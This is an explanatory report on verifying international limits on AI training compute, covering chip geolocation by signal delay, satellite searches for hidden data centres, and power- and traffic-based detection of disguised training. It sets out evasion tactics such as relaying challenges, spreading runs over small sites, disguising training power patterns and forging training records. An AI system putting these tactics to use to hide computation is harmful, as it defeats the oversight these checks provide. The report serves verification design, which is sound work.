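An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but he can't make it look nearer than it is, because no signal travels faster than light. If he leaves a relay near the server and forwards each challenge to a chip in another country, the extra journey lengthens the reply time. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip (or a copy of its key) is near the server, but a slow one proves very little, since the chip may be on another continent or nearby on a congested line. For the same reason, a verifier can't use reply times to show that a particular region contains no chips.

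For export controls, a rough limit on a chip's distance from a known server can be enough. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so if a chip licensed for Singapore responds to a server there within 20 milliseconds over fibre, it is not on the mainland.

### Servers and slow networks

Signals take longer than the formula suggests because cables rarely run straight and network equipment delays traffic when it is busy. If a signal's effective speed is only half that of light in fibre, a reply from a chip 500 km away arrives after 10 milliseconds, and the verifier can conclude only that the chip is within 1,000 km. Brass and Aarne put the precision of delay methods at 10 to 1,000 km.

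The simplest remedy is to place trusted servers close to the data centres. Using several servers also helps, because the chip must be inside every circle. The verifier has to choose the sites carefully, keep them secure and update the setup as networks change. IAPS still estimates that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

A verifier could also learn how long replies usually take from various places and use that to estimate the chip's position. This is more precise but weakens the guarantee. A private fibre line avoids the congestion that the verifier has allowed for, so a chip at the end of one could reply sooner than expected and seem closer than it is. The reply time still sets a maximum distance for the chip, because no signal can travel faster than light.

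The time the chip spends preparing its answer also matters, because every unexplained millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance. This is a serious problem for the H200 fingerprint, whose program takes 2.9 seconds. A cheat who found a way to run it just 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognise the problem and say that solving it will take repeated attempts to break the system. A signature takes far less time than the fingerprint program, so for now signatures give better timing, but they rely on the key that an attacker might copy.

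### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has built a location check that combines attestation with signal delay. Before the check was released, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as an optional update that would estimate a chip's location by comparing its signal delays to Nvidia's servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, the estimates are about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation.

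The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install an open-source program on their servers to collect readings from the chips and send them to an Nvidia cloud service. Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of chip but includes attestation only for the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100s in the example agreement belong to the older Hopper generation.

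Fleet Intelligence was initially optional, but by early November Nvidia required it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites. Even if each of those chips equalled two H100s, they would make up only about 1% of the world stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia has given no start date and described no penalty for non-compliance.

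Congress may soon require something similar. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, which originally called for "a location verification mechanism on export-controlled advanced chips", as quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives privately reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account, but its November announcement makes it hard to argue that a rough location check is infeasible.

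In early December 2026, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence act, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence act, which it has done every year for half a century. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. It does not require signal delay, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a lay reader's critique of the version a House committee passed in March, notes that the department could choose periodic audits instead.

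That choice would affect how much smuggling the law catches. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in every one, signal-delay checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

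Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in the delay method and wants inspections to supplement it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

### The backdoor dispute

China objects to these measures. In the summer of 2025, its cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to get into a system). A comment on the Schneier on Security post *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes the allegation that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown features in Nvidia's chips.

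Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, replies that a location check would only confirm a chip's approximate region and would collect much less data than the power and temperature readings operators already record. This is a fair description of the check itself, because a chip can sign a number and return it without accepting any command to stop working.

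However, publishing the code of the Fleet Intelligence program does not show what the rest of the chip can do, and a Chinese buyer has to trust the whole chip, including the proprietary parts that outsiders can't examine. American proposals also give some grounds for suspicion. Brass and Aarne suggest that regulators could combine location checks with "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip whose location they could not confirm. The two governments might accept such a function as a penalty under an agreement they had both signed, but when one government imposes it on the other's companies, it looks much like the remote shutdown that Beijing complained about.

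### Chips that do not answer

A chip can reply to a delay check only if it is switched on and connected. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) notes that these checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when a smuggler is likely to divert them. A chip may also fail to reply because it has broken down, its owner has disconnected it from the internet for security, or a cable has broken. If 1% of a million registered chips did not reply on a given day for such reasons, that would be 10,000 chips, as many as the example agreement's threshold run needs.

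Knowing which chips are silent still helps in deciding where to send inspectors, and Avellar proposes using delay checks first and inspections when something looks wrong. Suppose that 10,000 chips are silent for innocent reasons and a cheat has disconnected another 10,000. If inspectors ask to see five silent chips chosen at random, they have a 97% chance of picking at least one that the owner can't produce, because half of the silent chips are hidden. If 100,000 chips are silent for innocent reasons, inspectors need to ask for about 32 to have a 95% chance. Both numbers are far below the 300 checks they would need if they sampled from the whole register.

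This advantage disappears if a cheater can copy keys, because substitute devices will answer for the missing chips undetected. Inspectors would then have to keep checking a random sample of all registered chips, including those that reply promptly.

### From export controls to a treaty

Avellar suggests that export controls could be used to test methods for later international agreements. They could provide experience of timing errors and of how many chips stop responding on an ordinary day. But the United States enforces its export controls alone, largely on chips that American companies designed, and mainly wants to know whether those chips have reached a forbidden country. The parties to the example agreement would have to convince each other, and most of the chips would be in countries where their owners may lawfully keep them.

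China would need to know whether American chips were at the 50 declared sites or somewhere else in the United States. Locating a chip to within 500 km leaves a search area of about 785,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Texas. Even CSET's best figure of 20 miles (32 km) leaves about 3,200 square kilometres, roughly twice the area of Greater London. An undeclared data centre could be close enough to a declared one that the delays would not distinguish them.

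Keys are also less convincing when the two sides are rivals. Nvidia creates the keys in its own chips, so Chinese inspectors would have to trust that it had kept no copies and issued no certificates for chips that don't exist. American inspectors would have to trust Huawei in the same way. Fingerprints would reduce the need for this trust if both sides recorded them together at the packaging plant. But the company that designed a chip knows the most about how it works, so it would be best placed to write a program that imitates the chip's fingerprint.

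The two sides would also need servers that both trusted. Fleet Intelligence measures delays to servers that Nvidia runs, which suits an American export official but gives China little assurance about a data centre in Texas. China would want its own server within a few hundred kilometres of that site, and the United States would want one near each Chinese site.

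## Looking for undeclared data centres

Chip counts and location checks both start from a register, so neither can reveal a data centre full of unregistered chips. To find one, the verifier has to look for the building. Under the example agreement, each side would search the other's territory for any undeclared site, or group of sites, that holds about 10,000 H100s.

### The traces a data centre leaves

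Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW day and night, roughly as much as 9,000 American homes, and needs equipment outside the building to remove the heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building; rows of backup diesel generators along the walls; and a nearby substation that connects the site to the grid.

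A verifier can photograph all of this from orbit without asking the host state. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes satellite imagery as a national technical means. It puts energy monitoring in the same category, but a verifier without the host's cooperation would have to get the grid data through espionage. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites and can look at a building from the side, but a state can close its airspace to them. Seismic sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling compressors, even underground, but only from close by, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Koopmanschap and Barten expect little from intercepted communications, because a training cluster's heavy traffic stays inside the building.

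Construction is the easiest stage to watch. Free satellite images with ten-metre resolution can show cleared land and new buildings. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which still gives far more warning than a 29-day training run. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares such images with a developer's announcements about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was at best nearly finished in August. The developer may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images gave outsiders a reason to question the announcement.

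An ordinary satellite photograph shows little about whether a finished data centre is running, but it sometimes shows that the fans are moving. Satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* cites such smears as part of the evidence that a building at Huawei's Horinger site, in Inner Mongolia, was operating in August 2026.

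Thermal cameras could provide more direct evidence. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists expects the heat from data halls and chillers to be visible at that resolution, but leaves testing this to future research. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared especially promising for finding concealed data centres because so much heat is hard to mask, but they acknowledge that a state could put a data centre underground or release its heat where a satellite would not notice it.

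Analysts can also estimate a site's size from its cooling equipment. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Its estimates of how much power the computers use are usually less precise, falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Estimating the number of chips from the power adds more uncertainty, because the analyst has to guess which chips are inside.

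The type of chip also affects how easy a cluster is to detect. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Inner Mongolian site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power for its computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. That is twice what a cluster of real H100s needs. A secret cluster with the capacity of 10,000 H100s would therefore draw about 21 MW if China built it with Huawei chips, which would make it easier to find than one built with smuggled Nvidia chips.

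### How detection changes with size

Koopmanschap and Barten compared clusters of three sizes with the ordinary buildings around them.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else an analyst would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
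| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A data centre with 10,000 H100s has cooling equipment that looks too big for its building, because the chips fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building is unusual enough to justify closer inspection. A site with 1,000 H100s does not stand out in this way, because cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW and smaller sites use the same chillers as a hotel.

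Electricity records have a similar limit. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a data centre's consumption hardly changes. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some drawing as much as 500 MW. At 100 kW, the load of 100 H100s, the United States has millions of possible look-alikes. Operators who generate their own electricity do not appear in utility records.

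The best evidence for a limit near 10 MW comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all four sites below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails. The program found every site above 10 MW, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many there were. If there were 20, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86%. They acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the results do not show whether the program can find sites whose owners are trying to hide them.

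Some large data centres are hard to recognise even when nobody is hiding them. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

It is also easier to recognise a data centre in a picture than to find one in a country. Epoch AI usually starts its searches with a company announcement, a news report or a permit. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched one county for cleared land and compared the buildings they found with an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and says that automated detection remains mostly conceptual. The Federation's guide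 covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, well above the size that Clymer's program recognised.

Cost is another obstacle for private groups. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so imaging all of China once would cost at least $144 million. A state with its own satellites would not pay those prices, though its analysts would still have to examine the images.

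Even so, public searches have improved quickly. Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%), compared with 15% in the data that Koopmanschap and Barten used. Most of the sites are in the United States, where companies announce their projects and local governments publish permits. A verifier searching for a secret site could not rely on either source.

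### The cost of false alarms

Undeclared AI data centres would be rare among the buildings that resemble them, so even an accurate detector would mostly flag innocent sites. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country has 10,000 buildings of a suitable size and five of them contain hidden clusters. A program recognises 90% of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 2% of the other buildings:

real alerts = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

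false alerts = 9,995 × 0.02 ≈ 200

The verifier would get about 204 alerts, of which four or five would be real. If the verifier looked for smaller clusters and had to consider 100,000 buildings, the same error rate would produce about 2,000 false alerts.

The first step in following up an alert is to buy a new high-resolution image, which costs between a few hundred and several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At $1,000 each, images of all 204 buildings would cost about $200,000, less than 0.1% of the $310 million that 10,000 H100s cost in 2025. But a sharper image may confirm only that a building has a chiller, without showing whether it is a data centre.

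Visits are more conclusive but much slower. A team that inspected two buildings a week would need about two years to see them all, so finishing within the 29 days of a threshold run would take about 25 teams. The host state would also have to let them into some 200 factories, hospitals and perhaps military sites that contain no cluster. If it refused, the verifier would not know whether the state was hiding a cluster or an unrelated secret.

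A second source of evidence could shorten the list. If electricity records showed the steady consumption of a data centre at 80% of the real sites and 5% of the false ones, the verifier would be left with about 14 buildings, three or four of them real, but would have dropped one real site that the satellite had found. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining images and power data because they are independent, so a building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. That independence holds for a site nobody has tried to hide. A state that built a secret cluster would probably disguise both its appearance and its power supply, so the second check would help less than the calculation suggests.

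### Better algorithms need fewer chips

The size of the cluster that the verifier has to find keeps falling. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so developers can reach a given capability with a third of the compute they needed a year earlier. The chips improve too, performing about 1.6 times as many operations per unit of energy each year. If both trends continued after the example agreement took effect, a system that needed 10^25 FLOP at the start would later need much less:

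| Years after the start | Compute needed for the same capability | H100s needed to finish in 29 days | Power with H100s | Power with the newest chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3,300 | 3.3 MW | 2.1 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,100 | 1.1 MW | 0.4 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 370 | 0.4 MW | 0.1 MW |

(The last column assumes that the newest chips at the start are as efficient as H100s. In reality newer chips already do better, which would lower every figure in it.)

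After one year, the cluster would be about the size of the largest site that Clymer's program missed. After three years, a cluster of the newest chips might fit in a shipping container. The parties could lower the threshold each year to keep covering the same capability, but that would not make the smaller sites easier to see.

The trend matters less if the parties only want to prevent either side from building the world's most capable system. Scher and Thiergart point out that better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, so the leading systems may still need very large clusters. Preventing a fixed dangerous capability, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, is harder because the compute needed to reach it keeps falling whatever the leading developers do. Algorithmic progress could also speed up if AI systems take over more of the research.

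### Training across many sites

A cheat could also split a training run between several sites. This used to be difficult because the sites had to exchange so much data. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on its own portion of the training data, and the groups combine their proposed changes to the model's weights before taking the next step. For a model with 100 billion weights, one set of changes might take up 200 gigabytes. If the sites exchanged a set every ten seconds, each would need a connection of about 160 gigabits per second.

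DiLoCo, a method developed at Google DeepMind, reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares the accumulated changes. Clark (2025) reports that a later version, Streaming DiLoCo, reduced the required bandwidth by a factor of about 100 while producing models of similar quality. In the example above, the connection would need to carry only 1.6 gigabits per second, which commercial fibre services can provide.

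DeepMind's tests used models with billions of weights, so they don't show how well the method works at the scale of the example agreement. The company Prime Intellect showed that distributed training works in practice by using an open version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights. That run was far below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each weight and each token (a word or part of a word) in the data, so a model of that size would have to process about 170 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than developers normally use.

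Google has spread much larger runs across several data centres. It trained its first Gemini models on groups of 4,096 chips, and Scher and Thiergart cite public estimates of 12 to 19 such groups, or about 49,000 to 78,000 chips. But Google connected the groups with its own high-capacity network and kept them synchronised throughout training. A secret threshold run across many small sites would have to be large, like Gemini's, and also manage with much less communication, as the small INTELLECT-1 run did.

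The cost of splitting a run between sites is uncertain. Scher and Thiergart suppose that a run on 100,000 H100s split between 20 sites costs 30% more than a run in one place. They chose that figure to illustrate what a state could afford, and did not measure it. If the same 30% applied under the example agreement, a state would need 13,000 H100s instead of 10,000 to finish in 29 days. The extra chips would cost about $93 million at the 2025 price. The state could put all 13,000 in 13 sites of 1,000, each drawing about 1 MW and cooled by the kind of chillers found on a hotel.

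However, the state would then have 13 secrets to keep instead of one. If the verifier had a 10% chance of discovering each site independently, it would have a 75% chance of discovering at least one. Even at 5% per site, the chance would be almost half. More sites also mean more builders, technicians and suppliers who might talk. The sites would also have to exchange data for weeks, giving intelligence agencies a trace that a single isolated cluster does not produce. That trace would be faint if the traffic were encrypted and no heavier than that of an ordinary business.

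A cheat might try to use consumer graphics cards, which most proposals do not track. Scher and Thiergart expect informants or intelligence agencies to notice an attempt to gather enough of them, but routinely monitoring these cards would raise serious privacy problems.

### How much could remain hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. They consider a site at the upper end difficult to conceal. Epoch AI has mapped one of similar computing capacity at Horinger in China, though Huawei was not hiding it. But even 10,000 H100-equivalents are enough for the example agreement's threshold run.

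The number of chips that investigators can't account for, on the order of a million, sets a looser limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Running them all in one place would take about 1,000 MW, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates is as much electricity as around a million American homes use. A state would have great difficulty hiding a site that large, so visibility limits a single cluster much more tightly than the number of missing chips does. With distributed training, however, a state could use chips in many places for the same run, so the total number of hidden chips would matter more than the size of the largest hidden building.

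Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for buildings. They cite an estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data-centre power consumption in 2024, so inspectors who visited every medium-sized data centre would spend most of their time at sites without AI chips. Some of those sites run classified government networks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, including intelligence work and whistleblower programmes.

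Even with tracking, the verifier would have to find chips that were already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if tracking works, the verifier will need to search only when the agreement begins, but they also warn about falling compute requirements, which suggests a longer search. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about nine and a half months to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the verifier might reasonably ignore it at first. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, then two years later the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about a month. The verifier would then have to search for clusters that had been too small to matter when the parties signed.

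## Checking what declared chips compute from outside the chip

Suppose inspectors have confirmed that a declared data centre in Texas holds 10,000 H100s, but don't know what the chips are doing. The operator can use the same chips to train a model, answer customers' questions or run a climate simulation, and can switch between these jobs by loading different software. Under the example agreement, the operator might declare that the site only runs finished models for customers. The verifier needs to test that claim, preferably with instruments the operator doesn't control and without reading the operator's code.

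### How training differs from inference

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips run the model on a batch of data (the forward pass), calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error (the backward pass), then combine their results and update the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and inference needs only the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much energy for the same number of tokens. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that no disguise can remove this difference. An operator can spread the energy use over a longer time or train less, but updating the weights always requires the extra work.

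The repeated steps also make power draw rise and fall regularly during training. Chips draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange results, and in a large run they all go through this cycle together about once a second. During inference, requests arrive at irregular times and the mix of requests changes constantly, so power draw fluctuates irregularly. Memory use also differs, because training has to store proposed changes to the weights and intermediate results alongside the weights themselves.

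Training and inference have usually differed most in the traffic between chips. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to restrict what a site can do. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Those outside links could carry text but would be too slow for the data that groups must exchange to train a model together.

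Suppose such a group produces 100,000 tokens a second. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that a chatbot service adds about 200 bytes of formatting to each token, so the group would need to send about 0.16 gigabits per second. For the earlier example model with 100 billion weights, ordinary training needed a thousand times that rate, but Streaming DiLoCo needed only ten times. A limit with enough headroom for busy periods might therefore let some training through.

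### Tests against disguised training

In an often-cited result, a classifier identified AI training with 95% accuracy. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, traces the figure to the MIT Supercloud dataset, which records jobs whose users were not trying to hide anything. As of April 2026, Ansari found no systematic test against disguised jobs and no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, but researchers have since published both.

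Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a program to distinguish training from everything else. It was right 98.2% of the time, but it wrongly flagged 3.1% of the 30-second samples that contained no training. If the 50 declared American sites held 10,000 chips each, that rate would wrongly flag about 15,000 chips at any moment, so a verifier would have to look for patterns that persisted. The verifier could also rely on these readings only if the operator couldn't falsify them.

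The researchers then took turns improving the disguises and the detector. They tried 20 families of disguise, each time testing the detector on a family it had not been trained on. Its average accuracy was 92.2%, and it caught at least 99.6% of attempts to hide training spread over several chips, the case that matters most for a large run. It did worst when the evader could study an earlier version of the detector, catching between 43% and 87% of unfamiliar disguises. After the researchers added examples of those disguises to its training data, it caught them all. These results suggest that a verifier should keep its detector secret and update it often.

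With an outside probe, a verifier doesn't have to trust the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cable of a single H200 and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The weight update was especially easy to recognise because the chip's power draw drops briefly while it moves data.

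A detector caught three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time when trained on the other three. The fourth disguise mixed small updates to only a fraction of the weights into long stretches of inference. The detector caught it 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% of the time with an added rule for detecting the drop in power. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%. But these results all come from one chip running models with at most 21 billion weights, and fitting a probe to every chip in a large data centre would be a major undertaking.

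A meter on the building's power supply would be much easier to install, but it measures only the combined consumption of thousands of chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether the rhythm of training could still be detected in that total. Real training speeds up and slows down slightly, so a search for one fixed frequency misses it. Their program uses a method from sonar that divides the recording into short slices and finds the most plausible way the frequency drifted from one slice to the next. With at least two readings a second, it detected 96% or more of undisguised training runs within five minutes, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

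At that rate, the program would still produce about 144 false alarms a day across 50 sites if it made a separate decision every five minutes. Kimpson and colleagues instead combined a whole day's readings and set the false-alarm rate at 0.1% per run, which would mean about 18 false alarms a year for daily checks at 50 sites. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step could evade detection for long. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but the program still detected at least 87% of the runs from a full day's readings.

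In small experiments, this disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same training result by 93–267%. If that held at the scale of the example agreement, a 29-day run on 10,000 chips would take 56 to 106 days, giving the verifier more time to find it.

No one has yet repeated the building-level test at a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power readings and had to create their own model of inference because the work they built on lacked one. They also assigned 90% of the AI power to a single job, so their results are less informative about a site that serves customers and trains a model at the same time. Because the program detects a rhythm, other industrial or scientific loads with a similar cycle can trigger it.

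Even a perfect detector would show only whether chips were training a model. This could expose an operator's false claim to be doing no training, but many declared sites will train models legally. At those sites, the verifier needs to know how large each run was and whether the operator described it truthfully.

### Repeating part of a declared job

The verifier can test a description by repeating some of the work. During training, the operator saves the settings, the training data in the order the model saw them, and regular copies of the weights, called checkpoints. It gives the verifier a hash of each item, which is a short string calculated from the file. In practice, nobody can find a different file with the same hash, so the operator can keep its data private but can't change the record later without being detected.

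After the run, the verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. A machine that both sides trust loads the first checkpoint of each pair, trains on the recorded data and produces its own version of the second. If that version is close enough to the operator's, the segment passes.

A 29-day run with a checkpoint every hour would have 696 segments. If a tenth of them were false, checking 20 would give an 88% chance of finding at least one. Repeating 20 segments takes 3% of the original compute, but a trusted cluster of 100 chips would need 83 days to do it. With a checkpoint every six minutes, the same number of checks would take about eight days, but the operator would have to store 6,960 checkpoints, or about seven petabytes if each took up one terabyte.

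This check can show that the declared run took place, but it can't rule out other computation. An operator could use half its chips for an accurately declared run and the other half for a secret one, and every segment of the declared run would pass.

### Shavit's weight snapshots

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips keep evidence of what they are training. A large model is spread over many chips, each holding part of the weights. At random times, on average once every ten days, built-in software on each chip would briefly pause the job, copy the chip's weights to the operator's storage, and record their hash where the operator can't alter it. The times have to be random because an operator who knew them could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

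A set of weights identifies the training run that produced it. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, or have the servers brought to a neutral site. They confirm each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes of weights stored on it. For every hash, the operator must produce the matching weights and the full record of the training run that produced them. The verifier tests that record by repeating random segments of the training, then checks whether the run followed the rules. A chip used in a secret run would hold a hash that the operator couldn't explain without revealing the run or forging a record.

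The number of inspections depends on how likely one sampled chip is to provide evidence:

chance per chip = share of chips used in the run × chance that a used chip saved a snapshot

Suppose a country has a million H100s. Shavit cautiously assumes that the chips work at full speed, so a 30-day run of 10^25 FLOP would need only about 3,860 of them, or 0.39%. Each chip in the run has a 95% chance of saving at least one snapshot in that time, so an inspected chip has about a 0.37% chance of holding a snapshot from the run. Inspectors would need to check about 630 chips a month to have a 90% chance of catching the run. At the 40% utilisation assumed for the example agreement, the run would occupy 10,000 chips, and inspectors would need to check only about 240.

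These figures apply to runs of at least twice the limit. A snapshot from the first 10^25 FLOP doesn't prove a violation, because the operator might have stopped there. Shavit suggests using half the limit in the calculation, which would raise the monthly sample from 630 to about 1,250. For ten million chips three times as fast as an H100, he estimates 232,000 inspections a year without this adjustment. That would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

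The scheme's main weakness is that an operator might forge a training record that leads to the snapshot. Researchers have fooled earlier methods of proving how a model was trained, and Shavit leaves a secure method as an open problem. A state might also be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the original run. Some simple tricks are easy to counter. For example, an operator could present one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from random weights, but the agreement could require every run to start from weights generated by a known formula. The operator also has to hand over its hashes before it knows which tests the verifier will use.

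Some scientific jobs, such as climate models, have no neural-network weights to record, and Shavit knew of no reliable way to tell them from training. He therefore proposed exempting some chips from the snapshots, so the verifier could draw conclusions only about the rest. The classification experiments done since then have made it more realistic to check what the exempt chips are doing.

### When honest results differ

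Repeating a calculation on an AI chip often gives a slightly different answer. Chips store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. On a busy server, the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests arrive at once.

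A language model can magnify these differences, because one different word can change the rest of the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model given the same prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most probable next word. A verifier who required identical text would therefore accuse honest operators of cheating.

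Some developers try to eliminate the differences between repeated runs. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which an honest rerun matches the original bit for bit, so the verifier only has to check that the two results are equal. Both sides must use the same chip architecture, model and settings. Forcing chips to add numbers in a fixed order slows them down. *LLM-42* (2026) reduces this slowdown by letting the chips generate text normally, then replaying it in a fixed order and correcting any mismatch.

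Other methods accept small differences and measure them. At each position in the text, a model gives every possible token a score. The server adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. Karvonen and colleagues have the operator and the verifier use the same random numbers, so their choices should nearly always agree. When they don't, the verifier calculates

gap = highest total in the verifier's calculation − verifier's total for the operator's token

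Rounding differences in an honest run produce small gaps, but many gaps would be large if the operator secretly ran another model. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs on approved hardware. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With only 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly recognise a model whose weights had been crudely rounded to save memory. The verifier can also process a finished answer all at once, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating it.

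Allowing several types of chip makes the test less sensitive. For one model, differences between honest A100 and H200 servers made it harder to detect when the operator had slightly changed how randomly the model chose words. *IMMACULATE* (2026) instead compares each server's output with an ideal calculation at full precision, assuming that honest rounding errors follow a predictable pattern.

A mathematical proof that the server ran the right model would avoid repeating the work, but producing one is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion weights. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take about a month.

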